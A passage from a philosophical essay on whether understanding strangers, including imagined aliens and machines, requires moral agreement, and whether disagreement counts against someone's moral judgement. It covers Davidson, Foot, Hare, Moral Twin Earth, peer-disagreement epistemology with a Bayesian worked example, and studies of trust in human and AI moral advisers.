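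Davidson would want a translation of "vorn" to make sense of the aliens' behaviour as well as their verdicts, so he would not translate it as "wrong" just because the aliens would then be right about 90 of the 100 actions. He held that someone who honestly says "It is desirable that I stop smoking" has some inclination to stop. If "vorn" meant "wrong", the aliens would all sincerely believe that robbery was wrong and feel no inclination to avoid it. It is more charitable to suppose that "vorn" describes something that wrong actions usually have in common, perhaps that they leave someone worse off.

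A charitable interpreter would look for something bad in the actions that "tesk" covers. She might learn that interrupting an alien's sleep or speech makes it lose a thought forever. Much of the disagreement would then disappear, since she too thinks it bad to destroy what people treasure.

### Must we share desires in order to interpret them?

Ludwig objects that desires don't play the same part in interpretation as beliefs. We can often tell what someone believes by looking at what is in front of him, because beliefs are meant to match the world. Since desires are not, we have to infer them by asking which ones would make sense of his behaviour, given the beliefs we have already identified. We have to share many of his beliefs to do this, but we don't obviously have to share his desires.

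The interpreter could even measure how much the aliens mind doing what is tesk without minding it herself. Ludwig sets out the standard theory of rational choice, on which the expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how probable the agent thinks it is. Suppose an alien skips a meal to avoid what it thinks is a one-in-four chance of waking a sleeper. Let *m* be how much it minds missing the meal and *t* how much it would mind waking the sleeper. The alien has preferred a certain loss of *m* to an expected loss of *t*/4, so *t* must be at least 4*m*. The interpreter has to know what odds the alien had in mind to work this out, but she can still think it was silly to skip the meal.

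Robert Myers, who defends Davidson, replies that desires generally depend on beliefs about what we have reason to do. A chess player may have no desire to win by unnerving his opponents, because he thinks skill is what makes winning worthwhile. If our desires as a whole respond to such beliefs, and charity applies to these beliefs as it does to others, the interpreter will have to share many of them. Ludwig answers that the player may simply prefer developing his skill to winning by tricks, and that his judgement about what is worthwhile may express this preference. Both explanations fit the chess player, but the argument for shared values works only if Myers's is correct, because otherwise the aliens could have any coherent set of preferences.

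Lillehammer grants Davidson's account of interpretation but finds that only a few rather formal shared values follow from it, such as being consistent, taking all one's evidence into account and doing what one judges best on the whole. Davidson himself set fairness, justice and social welfare somewhat apart from these values and expected people to disagree about them. Lillehammer points out that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, even though their views of it conflict.

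Davidson also argued that a dispute is genuine only if both sides share criteria that determine who is right. On this view, people who know all the facts and still disagree must be using different concepts. Lillehammer thinks this conclusion is too hasty. People may agree that a compliment is right if it does someone good, but disagree about what is good for that person. The accepted criteria may not settle a new kind of case. Competent speakers also dispute the criteria, as when they argue about whether income tax is just. We could say that they have slightly different concepts of justice, but they would still have to decide which one to act on.

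So the argument from interpretation supports much less than Cooper wanted. It gives us good reason to expect that any stranger we understand will reason fairly coherently and share many of our everyday beliefs, and the oath-keeper who let a child drown does both.

### Wittgenstein on agreement in judgements

Wittgenstein is another source for the idea that understanding needs agreement. In section 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he wrote that people who communicate in a language must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. He compared this with measuring. However carefully we define a metre, there would be no such thing as measuring a table's length if people who measured it kept getting wildly different results. Likewise, if people never agreed about which actions were wrong, it is hard to see how they could share a word meaning "wrong".

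But the aliens' agreement with one another about what is tesk is enough to give the word a settled use. To learn it, the interpreter has to be able to apply it roughly as they do. After a few years she might judge new cases almost as well as a native and still see no reason to avoid what is tesk. Similarly, a cook who isn't Jewish can learn which foods are kosher, agree with the rabbi about every dish, and still eat bacon at home.

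Unlike dietary laws, many moral words don't come with explicit rules. John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things a community calls by some moral word may have nothing in common that an outsider could state in neutral terms. If so, an outsider who didn't see the point of admiring courage could memorise past examples of it but wouldn't know whether to call a new act courageous. Bernard Williams accepted in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an observer must grasp the point of such a word, but thought a sympathetic observer could do this in imagination, without adopting the values behind it.

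Williams's answer helps with the worry that strangers who have never felt our moral concerns couldn't understand them. A novelist who has never wanted to kill anyone can write a convincing murderer, but only because she knows what it is like to be angry. A being that had never cared about anything would have no such experience to draw on. The oath-keeper does care about something, so she could begin by imagining that the drowned child's parents feel betrayed. This isn't quite what they feel, but she could correct this by listening to them.

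### Foot and Anscombe on what can count as a reason

Davidson's argument concerns how much of a stranger's outlook we must share. Elizabeth Anscombe and Philippa Foot thought there were also limits on what a stranger could intelligibly want or value. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. She thinks we still need to hear what is desirable about it. He might enjoy the mud, treat it as a symbol, or just want something to call his own, but if he rejects every suggestion, we don't understand him.

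Foot made a similar point about morality in *Moral Beliefs* (1958). Nobody can make clasping the hands three times in an hour a good action just by sincerely praising it and urging others to do it. The gesture would need some background that gave it a point, such as being a prayer or a signal to a prisoner across the yard that he had a friend. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), she compared moral words with "rude". Rude behaviour gives offence by showing a lack of respect, so we can't call a man rude for walking slowly up to a front door unless something about it is disrespectful. Foot thought that moral words have conditions like this too, and that moral virtues must have some connection with human good and harm.

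This limit is real, but it leaves room for a lot of disagreement. People can agree that deaths and broken promises both matter morally but disagree strongly about which matters more. And once we consider aliens, we can hardly insist that morality concern only *human* good and harm. If alien sleepers lose something when they are woken, Foot's test allows the aliens to think waking them is wrong, even if a human would lose nothing. If the aliens could say only that waking a sleeper is tesk because it is tesk, Foot would presumably deny that "tesk" was a moral word, however guilty they felt.

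Lillehammer suggests that even the man with the mud might be intelligible on Davidson's account, if the rest of his attitudes were coherent and he generally responded to the world as we do. This need not conflict with Anscombe. If the man crosses town every week to fetch mud and turns down money for it, we can be sure that he wants it and still have no idea what he sees in it. Similarly, we might know that the aliens condemn waking sleepers but be unable to see why anyone would, in which case they would not meet Rini's condition.

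### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and learns their most general word of praise from a grammar book. He uses it for people who are meek and gentle. This puzzles the islanders, who use it for bold people who collect more scalps than average. But they know that he is praising the meek, and he knows that they are praising the scalp collectors, so they can argue about who deserves praise.

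If "good" just described whoever met the local standard, the missionary would be saying that some people were gentle and the islanders that others had many scalps. Both would be right, and they would have nothing to argue about. Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) summarises the reasoning that a real disagreement requires both sides to mean the same thing, and that the only meaning they can share here is commendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) adds that Hare therefore took moral disagreements to be clashes between something like commands rather than beliefs.

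On this approach, "tesk" means "wrong" and "vorn" doesn't, because the aliens use only "tesk" to condemn. The number of matching verdicts is irrelevant. The approach is too permissive if it implies that people could morally condemn anything, which Foot denies. Merli thinks Hare was partly right but was mistaken in trying to identify moral claims without looking at their content.

Hare also gives his missionary a good deal of help. Whoever wrote the grammar book must have noticed which people the islanders imitated, trusted and held up to their children, and must have recognised this as praise. So the example shows that we can understand people without agreeing about whom to praise, but it takes for granted that we can tell when they are praising someone. The encyclopedia's entry on relativism makes a related point about Davidson's argument, which is that moral words may be less like "tree"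 than like "amusing". We readily accept that another people finds different things amusing, and don't suspect a mistranslation. But we can do so only because we know laughter when we hear it. (Whether a being whose praise no human could recognise would have a morality is a question about who sets the standard.)

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed an example similar to Hare's but more careful, called Moral Twin Earth, in papers including *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992). It adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, which *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* (Geirsson 2014) describes in detail. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ instead of H2O, though it looks, tastes and quenches thirst the same way. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on the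 other planet could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". Putnam held that their words still referred to different liquids. If so, what a word refers to depends partly on what its speakers have been in contact with.

Richard Boyd thinks that moral words work in a similar way. On his theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word, meaning that as we investigate and correct ourselves, what we say about goodness tends to become approximately true of that property. This allows people to be badly mistaken about goodness and still be talking about it. It also gives Boyd an answer to Hare, since the missionary and the islanders might be referring to the same property, with at least one side very wrong about it.

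Horgan and Timmons designed Moral Twin Earth to block this answer. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They reason with these words about people's well-being, are normally disposed to do what they call right, and usually treat it as more important than anything else. But we are to suppose that the property that regulates "right" on Earth has to do with producing good consequences, while on the twin planet it has to do with following certain duties. Horgan and Timmons suggest that this difference might be partly due to temperament, because the twins feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and sympathy less.

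Suppose a visitor from Earth says that it would be right to lie to one patient for the sake of five others, and a twin says that it wouldn't. On Boyd's theory they are referring to different properties, so both may be correct, just as both men in Putnam's story may be correct about "water". Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong. They argue that explorers from Earth would translate the twins' "right" as "right" without hesitation and would take themselves to have a real moral disagreement with them, so the words must mean the same even though different properties regulate them.

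The thought experiment is good evidence that people can hold different moral theories and still understand one another. It doesn't show how far the differences could go, because the twins' morality is a lot like ours. For example, concern for duty and concern for good consequences both count against robbing one's neighbour. The twins' "wrong" has the same role as "tesk" and applies to many of the same acts as "vorn", so the case doesn't show whether a word's role or the acts it applies to matter more.

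Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* offers a contrasting case. On another planet, people call an action "right" only if it gives the heart a good workout, "permissible" if it involves going to the gym, and "obligatory" if doing it regularly burns fat and lengthens life. We would be tempted to say they were talking about exercise. But this example both changes what the words apply to and removes their moral role, so it doesn't separate the two either. A more revealing example would be people who felt deep guilt about missing the gym and shunned anyone who skipped it. Many of us would then say they had a strange morality of fitness, and we could probably see its appeal.

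### Do the twins really disagree with us?

The argument relies on our judgement that the disagreement is genuine, and not everyone shares that judgement. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, reports having no firm intuition about such cases. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told students about two people who gave opposite verdicts on the same act, such as killing a child for being unattractive. When both people came from the students' own culture, the students mostly thought that at least one of them must be mistaken. They were less inclined to say so when one belonged to an isolated warrior people, and less still when one was an extraterrestrial whose main aim was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. The students may have been relativists about such distant strangers, or they may have doubted that the extraterrestrial meant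 the same thing by "wrong" as they did. In either case, the sense of disagreement seems to weaken as the other person becomes more different from us.

Some critics therefore accept that we and the twins don't disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses this reply. Horgan and Timmons have defended the intuitions against an attempt to explain them away.

Merli argues that the case is underdescribed and becomes less convincing as we fill it in. If the twins would reach a different moral theory after full reflection, their moral practice must already differ from ours somewhere. If the difference is no greater than those among people on Earth, a realist who can explain how we all talk about the same thing can explain it for the twins as well. If the difference is much greater, we can be less confident that their word means "right".

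Merli also stresses the stipulation that our own reflection ends in a consequentialist theory. We now feel that the twins are talking about morality partly because their theory and ours both seem to get something right. But our better-informed descendants will have considered and rejected a theory like the twins'. Merli thinks they would deny that the twins meant the same thing by "right" as they do, and that we should defer to them. This argument is less persuasive. Chemists rejected the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but they don't conclude that its defenders weren't talking about burning.

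Lastly, Merli suggests that we and the twins still have something to disagree about even if our moral words differ in meaning, because we still have to decide what to do, all things considered. When we say what we ought to do in this sense, we may be endorsing a course of action rather than describing it. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman makes a similar point from the relativist side. If the Kikuyu say that there is nothing wrong with female circumcision and the Mbuti say that there is, a relativist can hold that both speak truly, because each has its own standard in mind. They still have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women.

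### Dogramaci: distant communities may not contradict each other

Dogramaci defends the commonsense view that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks. He calls the threat to this view the moral lottery. If a hundred communities contradict one another about morality and nothing sets ours apart, our views are very probably false. He replies that the communities may not be contradicting one another, and considers two leading accounts of what determines the content of people's beliefs.

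On the first account, people's beliefs have the contents that make the most of them true, within certain limits. Aztec priests cut the heart out of a sacrificial victim and thought this permissible. Dogramaci imagines an Egyptian who calls a sacrifice permissible only if the heart stays in the body. We make more of their beliefs true if we take their words for "permissible" to express two different moral concepts. Each can then be right by his own concept, much as the Aztecs said true things about avocados and the Egyptians about olives.

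Dogramaci insists that this isn't relativism. A relativist thinks that whether Caligula had a reason not to torture people depends on his outlook. On Dogramaci's view, our word "reason" has a fixed meaning, and in that sense Caligula had such a reason whatever his outlook. People within one community also share concepts, so a racist congressman can't make himself right by using moral words in his own way.

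On the second account, people's beliefs have whatever contents would make them most rational. The philosopher Robert Williams has used this account to argue, using two imaginary women, that distant communities do disagree. Sally has become a utilitarian after studying many cases and discussing them with people she trusts. She calls actions wrong on the basis of her theory and blames people who do them. Williams thinks she means what we mean by "wrong", even if utilitarianism is false, because she reached her view responsibly and it makes sense to blame people for wrongdoing. Suzy also blames people for what she calls wrong, but she applies the word directly to whatever fails to maximise happiness, without relying on a theory. If her word meant "wrong", her blaming would be reasonable but her way of applying the word would not, so the word has no definite meaning.

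Williams considers Suzy a strange case, but Dogramaci thinks most of us are like her. Someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it fine to eat has not consulted a theory of animal ethics. Dogramaci also doubts that Sally's careful thinking is enough to make a false moral theory rational to believe. If he is right about either point, the second account doesn't show that distant communities usually disagree.

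On the first account, the interpreter should call "tesk" a moral word but not translate it as "wrong", because it expresses the aliens' own concept, which is true of roughly the things they apply it to. On the second account, she would have to find out how they came to apply it. An alien that had reflected for years on what sleepers lose might mean "wrong" by it, but one that simply recoiled from waking them might not mean anything that definite.

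On Dogramaci's view, we can still understand strangers, since we can describe the Aztec's concept without using it ourselves. But the view has an uncomfortable consequence for moral argument. If the oath-keeper comes from a distant enough community, we both speak truly when we tell her she did wrong and she denies it in her own language. The child's parents would be right to feel that this misses the point, because they want her to see that she should have gone into the river.

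### *Moral Kombat*: disagreeing without meaning the same

Hare, Horgan and Timmons all assume that people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Elliott and Isserow reject this assumption. In one of their examples, Kano, who comes from another world, says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. Sonya, who comes from Earth, is horrified, and then discovers that "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they obviously still disagree, since he thinks it fine to torture anything that can talk. If "torture" had meant "play with" in his language, the disagreement would have disappeared.

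They apply this to Moral Twin Earth. Suppose Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, Kano says that it isn't, and they mean such different things by "obligatory" that both statements are true. Sonya also believes that people usually have weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from any benefit to themselves, and Kano believes that they don't. Neither needs the other's moral concepts to have a view about that. Because both moralities connect "obligatory" with motives, decisions and behaviour in similar ways but apply it to different actions, they are bound to conflict somewhere.

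A critic could say that "weighty reason" might also differ in meaning between the two worlds. Elliott and Isserow reply that the two outlooks would still have to connect with the rest of life in similar ways, or we would have no sense of disagreement to explain. They conclude that the outlooks would conflict at a more basic level. Geirsson also thinks that people can disagree while referring to different properties, because a word's meaning includes more than what it refers to. Even Putnam included in the meaning of "water" our ordinary picture of it as colourless and tasteless.

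Elliott and Isserow defend the view that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in a community's whole moral outlook. Horgan and Timmons object that people with different outlooks could then never grasp each other's moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that understanding "obligatory" in your own morality means knowing how it connects with blame, harm, promises and so on, and that anyone who knows this can imagine the connections arranged differently. Someone who couldn't would be unable even to wonder whether their own community was mistaken.

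Probably the best argument that understanding doesn't require agreement draws on a familiar experience. Anyone who remembers changing her mind about a moral question can understand a view she doesn't hold. But the argument works only if the unfamiliar morality uses concepts we already have. We can follow the idea that waking a sleeper is worse than robbing him because we know what sleep, loss and blame are.

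### How much agreement intelligibility needs

Almost none of these philosophers should translate "vorn" as "wrong", even though it matches our word in 90 cases out of 100. Boyd is the most likely exception, because if the same property regulates "vorn" and our "wrong", his theory seems to imply that the aliens, much like the idealised psychopath, are excellent judges of what is wrong but don't care about it. Even then, they would not be using the word to hold a moral view in any ordinary sense. If the interpreter accused one of them of doing something vorn, he would agree and not see why she had mentioned it.

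"Tesk" is the better candidate for translating "wrong", and the interpreter could reasonably enter it that way in her dictionary, with a note about sleepers. But its role in blame, guilt and excuse shows only that the aliens have a moral view. To see why anyone would hold that view, she also has to find something in the actions they condemn that could matter to someone. Hare was right that we can recognise a morality by how people use their moral words, but so was Foot that this doesn't make every moral claim intelligible.

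Understanding therefore requires very little agreement in verdicts. Ten matches in 100 might be enough, and perhaps even zero would be, if the aliens could explain what was at stake. We also do not need to hold the same principles or rank values alike. But we must share many ordinary beliefs and reason in roughly the same way, and each side must be able to recognise when the other is blaming, excusing or making amends. Both sides must also be capable of caring about some of the same kinds of thing, such as pain, loss or betrayal, so that each has a basis for imagining the other's concerns.

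This last requirement partly supports the second view. A being that cared about nothing we could care about would not be intelligible to us, however well it spoke. But the required overlap is much less than shared basic values, since two beings can both know what loss is and care about the loss of quite different things. The first two views about moral peers are therefore distinct, and they can have different implications for a stranger like the oath-keeper. We can understand why she stayed on the bank, because we know what it is to be bound by a promise, though most of us would still have gone in after the child.

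## Whether disagreement counts against someone's moral judgement

We can see why the oath-keeper stayed on the bank and still think she is a poor judge of right and wrong. If someone asked how we knew, we would probably point to the drowned child. She could point to the oaths we break and say the same about us. It isn't obvious that either side learns anything about the other's judgement just from the disagreement.

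A moral peer needn't be an epistemic peer, someone we think is about as likely as we are to be right. But reliability matters when we decide whose advice to take and whom to trust with power. It also matters even if the capacity to exchange moral reasons is enough for recognition as a moral peer, because we still have to find out whether a newcomer has that capacity. If a man says he has perfect pitch and then gets every note wrong, we stop believing him. If a machine said it understood cruelty but saw nothing wrong with any of the clearest examples, we would doubt its claim too. So agreement on easy cases can be evidence of moral capacity, even if it isn't part of that capacity.

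### Ann and Beth

Philosophers usually call two people epistemic peers if they are equally intelligent, careful and well informed. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) instead says that you count a friend as your peer on a question if, before considering it, you think you would both be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. He argues that if you do disagree, you should give her conclusion as much weight as your own.

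Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. You have always regarded her as equally good at judging races. If you could be 70% confident that you were right this time, you could be 70% confident the next time you disagreed, and the time after that. After enough races, you could conclude that you were a much better judge than she is, without ever checking a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that you should have been only 50% confident to begin with.

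In ethics, this seems to require us to give up nearly every controversial belief we have, since most of us know thoughtful people who disagree with us about abortion or the death penalty. Elga replies that we seldom count such people as peers on these questions. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these related questions. So even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. A disagreement about a long multiplication would be different, because Ann could judge Beth's arithmetic by Beth's training and past results without having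 a view about the answer.

One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about souls and infants. She and Beth disagree about the whole group of questions, so she should set them all aside and ask who is more likely to be right about them. Elga answers that once Ann has set so much aside, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's moral judgement. She may still know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but she would have to use her ethical and political views to decide whether people with those talents tend to be good at ethics.

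Elga's account seems accurate about how people come to discount their opponents. But Beth can discount Ann in the same way, so the argument gives the rest of us no reason to trust one of them more than the other. It also implies that we should defer most to people who already agree with us on related questions. Elga accepts this but denies that it means ignoring everyone else. We should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but the mere fact that someone disagrees may carry little weight. A stranger like the oath-keeper may therefore be able to persuade us by explaining her opinion, even if simply stating it would not.

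### Setting the disputed belief aside

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence. When I decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with me, I mustn't rely on the reasoning that led me to my side of the dispute. Otherwise a beginner could dismiss a roomful of experts on the grounds that he is right and so they must be wrong. Independence also rules out the quickest argument that the oath-keeper has bad judgement, which is that she let a child die for the sake of an oath.

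Christensen's general view works well in simple cases. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Even philosophers who reject the view tend to agree that both friends should become much less confident in their answers.

Independence does allow me to consider how I reached my answer. Suppose I worked out my share as $43 on paper, checked it several times with a calculator, and felt perfectly alert. My friend says she did all this too and still got $45. Two people this careful almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. She may be joking, or may only have gone through the motions. I can rule these things out more easily for myself than for her, so I can remain confident without assuming that $43 is correct. The same reasoning applies if a visitor calmly says there is nothing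 wrong with torturing children for fun. We would be right to suspect a joke or a bad translation before concluding that a competent judge had considered the matter and disagreed.

The oath-keeper is not joking, and we have not mistranslated her. To show that her judgement is poor without relying on our view about the child, we would need other evidence, such as signs that she contradicts herself or takes oaths seriously only when keeping them suits her.

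Many philosophers reject the conciliatory view, which is that disagreement with an epistemic peer should make us much less confident. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that the view has had a largely negative reception, and *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* criticises the step from Christensen's principle to that view. Thomas Kelly holds that what each side may reasonably believe typically depends on who has in fact judged the evidence correctly, so if we have, we can often stand firm. This is attractive when we disagree with Caligula, but a person who has judged badly usually thinks he has judged well, so Kelly's view gives neither side a way to tell which of them may stand firm.

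### When there is hardly any common ground

The more issues we disagree with someone about, the more beliefs Independence requires us to set aside, and the less we have left for judging their reliability. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, points out that this takes away our grounds for trusting them as well as our usual grounds for dismissing them, so Independence doesn't force us to take everyone seriously.

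She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first is a friend who agrees with you on every other moral question. The second is a political opponent who disagrees with you about many of them. The third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. Your friend's disagreement should trouble you most, because you have plenty of independent reason to think her a good judge and no such reason in Clarisse's case.

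Christensen and Vavova think we should revise our beliefs only to the extent that we have independent reason to think the other party as reliable as we are. Under this rule, the lack of a reason to trust Clarisse is enough to dismiss her. A stronger rule would require us to revise whenever we had no independent reason to think ourselves more reliable, so we would need a reason to dismiss her. Christensen and Vavova reject this stronger rule because it leads to scepticism about everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in his breakfast waffle and learned from him that only people in foil hats can think straight. This man disputes our ability to think at all, so we can't defend ourselves without assuming something he denies.

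The weaker rule lets us keep our beliefs, but Vavova is explicit that it doesn't show the stranger is a bad judge. She gives the example of someone who doubts that an ice jam is causing a leak in your office. If you know nothing else about him, he could be a Californian who has never seen snow or a man from Wisconsin who has dealt with dozens of these leaks, so you can't call him your equal or your inferior. We would be in much the same position with an alien whose morality differed from ours at every point.

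Kieran Setiya thinks this should worry us more than it worries Vavova. He argues that if there is no fact about what we should think of the alien's judgement, there should be no fact about what we should believe on the questions the alien disputes. Vavova replies that the conciliatory view covers only one kind of evidence, the evidence of error we get from disagreeing with people we have reason to respect. Where the view doesn't apply, we may have other good reasons to go on believing that cruelty is wrong. This seems a fair reply, though she still needs to explain what those reasons are.

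On Vavova's view, a slightly unusual moral opinion can give us reason to doubt our own, while a completely alien one can't. This may seem backwards, but moral reformers have often shared a great deal with the people they criticised. An abolitionist in a slave-owning town might have worshipped in the same church as his neighbours, loved his children as they did and kept his promises. His neighbours would have had good reason to think him a decent judge, so his dissent about slavery should have troubled them.

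The oath-keeper is closer to the abolitionist than to Clarisse. We agree with the oath-keeper about promises, debts and probably most kinds of violence, so we have plenty of evidence for judging her. If we found her thoughtful and fair on these subjects, her view about the river should make us at least slightly less sure of our own.

The number of people who disagree with someone is a poor substitute for common ground in judging whether they are a moral peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sarah McGrath regards being an outlier as a reason not to count someone as a peer, whatever their other credentials. This makes sense among people who have had the same opportunity to think about a question, but a lone alien visitor would be an outlier only because there were so many of us and one of it. Elga thinks that if 99 of your peers disagree with you, you should largely give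 way, provided they reached their conclusions independently. Human beings share an evolutionary history and learn much of their morality from one another, so we are far from being eight billion independent judges. Likewise, the same verdict from a thousand copies of one machine would be little more evidence than the verdict of a single copy.

### What disagreement does to the odds

If I trust my own record, I can work out what a disagreement implies about someone else. Suppose I answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly 90% of the time. I meet a stranger who is either just as reliable or guessing, and I think the two are equally likely. We answer the same question and disagree.

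If the stranger is reliable, we disagree only when one of us is right and the other wrong. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, assuming that our mistakes are independent. If the stranger is guessing, we disagree half the time. A disagreement is therefore more to be expected from a guesser, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the stranger is reliable:

(0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 26%

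Three disagreements on separate questions have a probability of about 0.006 (0.18³) if the stranger is reliable and 0.125 (0.5³) if not. After them, the probability that the stranger is reliable falls to about 4%. If we had agreed on the first question, it would have risen to about 62%.

My confidence in my first answer falls and then mostly recovers. It starts at 90%, drops to about 79% after the first disagreement, and is back to about 88% after the third, because by then I am fairly certain that the stranger is guessing. Christensen describes the same pattern using almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs get 98% of their facts right, and the rest, from a careless publisher, get only 1% right. If your almanac contradicts mine on one fact, I should become much less sure of that fact, but after 17 contradictions in a row I should conclude that you have one of the bad almanacs and go back to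 trusting mine.

I began with more confidence in myself than in the stranger. This distinguishes my reasoning from the reasoning Elga called absurd in the case of the horse races, where I also conclude that I am the better judge without checking any answers. In Christensen's example, I am likewise supposed to be extremely sure from the start that my own almanac is not one of the bad ones.

If I am only guessing, I disagree with a stranger half the time whether they are reliable or guessing too, so our disagreements are no evidence of which they are. The table starts from a 50% probability that the stranger is reliable and shows how that probability changes with my own record.

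| How often I am right | After one disagreement | After three disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 4% |
| 70% | 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 70% |

If I am usually wrong, a stranger who keeps disagreeing with me is probably a good judge. But I may be as unsure about myself as about the stranger, and give each of us an even chance of being 90% reliable or just guessing. Three disagreements then lower the probability that I am reliable from 50% to 34%, and lower the stranger's equally. I learn that at least one of us is probably a bad judge, but not which one.

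The case against the stranger rests on my trust in my own moral record, and it's hard to see how anyone could check such a record without a list of correct moral answers. The friends in the restaurant can check theirs with a calculator. I can make a modest check by counting how often I have changed my mind. If I have reversed three of the ten moral opinions I held at age twenty, then on each of those three I was either wrong then or am wrong now. That makes at least three mistakes in twenty answers, ten from each age, so my average accuracy across both ages is at most 85%. I may have improved, but I would need some reason to think so besides my agreement with my present opinions.

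The calculation also treats each disagreement as separate evidence. The talking car and the parents might disagree about saving strangers, giving to distant charities and leaving money to one's children, but all three disputes could come from disagreeing about whether we may favour our own families. They would then count as roughly one disagreement, and the figure should stay nearer 26% than 4%. This makes Elga's point less damaging to Beth than it first appears. Ann can predict Beth's view on abortion because Beth's opinions are connected, which is also why Ann shouldn't count each of them as a separate mistake.

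A stranger who disagrees with us a great deal is also unlikely to be guessing. The aliens in the previous section applied their word "tesk" to only ten of 100 actions that humans call wrong. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would condemn about 50 of them and practically never as few as ten, so the aliens were clearly following some standard. They may care about different things or be answering a slightly different question, but we can't conclude from the low score alone that they are careless or stupid.

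I am uncomfortable judging a person in this way. Marušić and White ask whether our response to disagreement leaves us able to engage with other people as epistemic agents, and they consider this as much an ethical question as an epistemological one. In the calculation, I treat the stranger like a thermometer that I suspect is broken, because I never ask why she gave her answers. If that were all I did, I would be taking something like Strawson's objective attitude towards her, even if my arithmetic were correct. The calculation may help me decide whether to take her advice, but I still have to answer her objections.

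### How people treat those who disagree

*Moral Conviction* (2005), by Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis, reported four studies that separated moral conviction from other kinds of strong opinion. The researchers asked people how willing they would be to have someone who disagreed with them as, for example, a friend or the owner of a shop they used. In one experiment, students expected to meet someone with an opposing view, and the researchers measured how far away they sat. People kept more social and physical distance when they saw the issue as moral, even after the researchers allowed for how strong their opinions were in other respects. Groups divided on such an issue also showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it.

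Luttrell and Togans (2021) illustrate the distinction with two people who dislike eating meat, one because she thinks producing it is immoral and the other because he doesn't like the taste. They cite further studies in which people who saw their attitudes as moral were less willing to compromise and felt more animosity towards those who disagreed. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and adds that moral convictions are comparatively immune to peer influence. Elga recommends roughly the opposite, since he thinks most of us should defer to other people much more than we do.

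In *Why Are Some Moral Beliefs Perceived to Be More Objective Than Others?* (2012), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley examined a possible reason for this intolerance. They found that people who thought a moral belief was objectively true were less open when someone disagreed and thought worse of that person's morals. People also regarded a belief as more objective when they thought more people shared it. If this extends to newcomers, people would be especially hostile to an alien that denied something nearly all humans accept. Thinking that a question has a correct answer gives us a reason to think that whoever disagrees with us is mistaken, but much less reason to think that they are wicked.

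The most detailed evidence about machines comes from *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), which reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, a final sample of 1,008 people in the United Kingdom each read two dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of people hiding in a cellar. They gave their own verdict, saw an adviser's recommendation and rated their trust in the adviser on a seven-point scale. Some participants were told that both advisers were human experts, and others that both were AI systems. One adviser always appealed to the greater good and the other to a duty, such as the duty not to kill. The second study, with 1,030 people, included dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether a woman should spend a week building houses for charity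 or keeping her lonely, housebound mother company.

In both studies, people trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. But agreement had a larger effect on trust. When Myers and Everett included agreement in their analysis, its standardised coefficients ran from 0.48 to 0.63, so people whose agreement was one standard deviation higher gave trust ratings about half a standard deviation higher. The coefficients for having a human adviser ran from 0.14 to 0.32.

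Agreement also explained much of the distrust of utilitarian advisers. In the second study, people trusted advisers who appealed to duty considerably more than utilitarian ones, with a coefficient of 0.42. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, the preference shrank to 0.11 in the dilemmas about killing, and they found no significant preference in the dilemmas about whom to help. So disagreement accounted for most of the distrust of advisers who wanted to help strangers, but people had some further objection to advisers who recommended killing. That objection was stronger when the adviser was human, perhaps because utilitarian advice from an AI surprised participants less.

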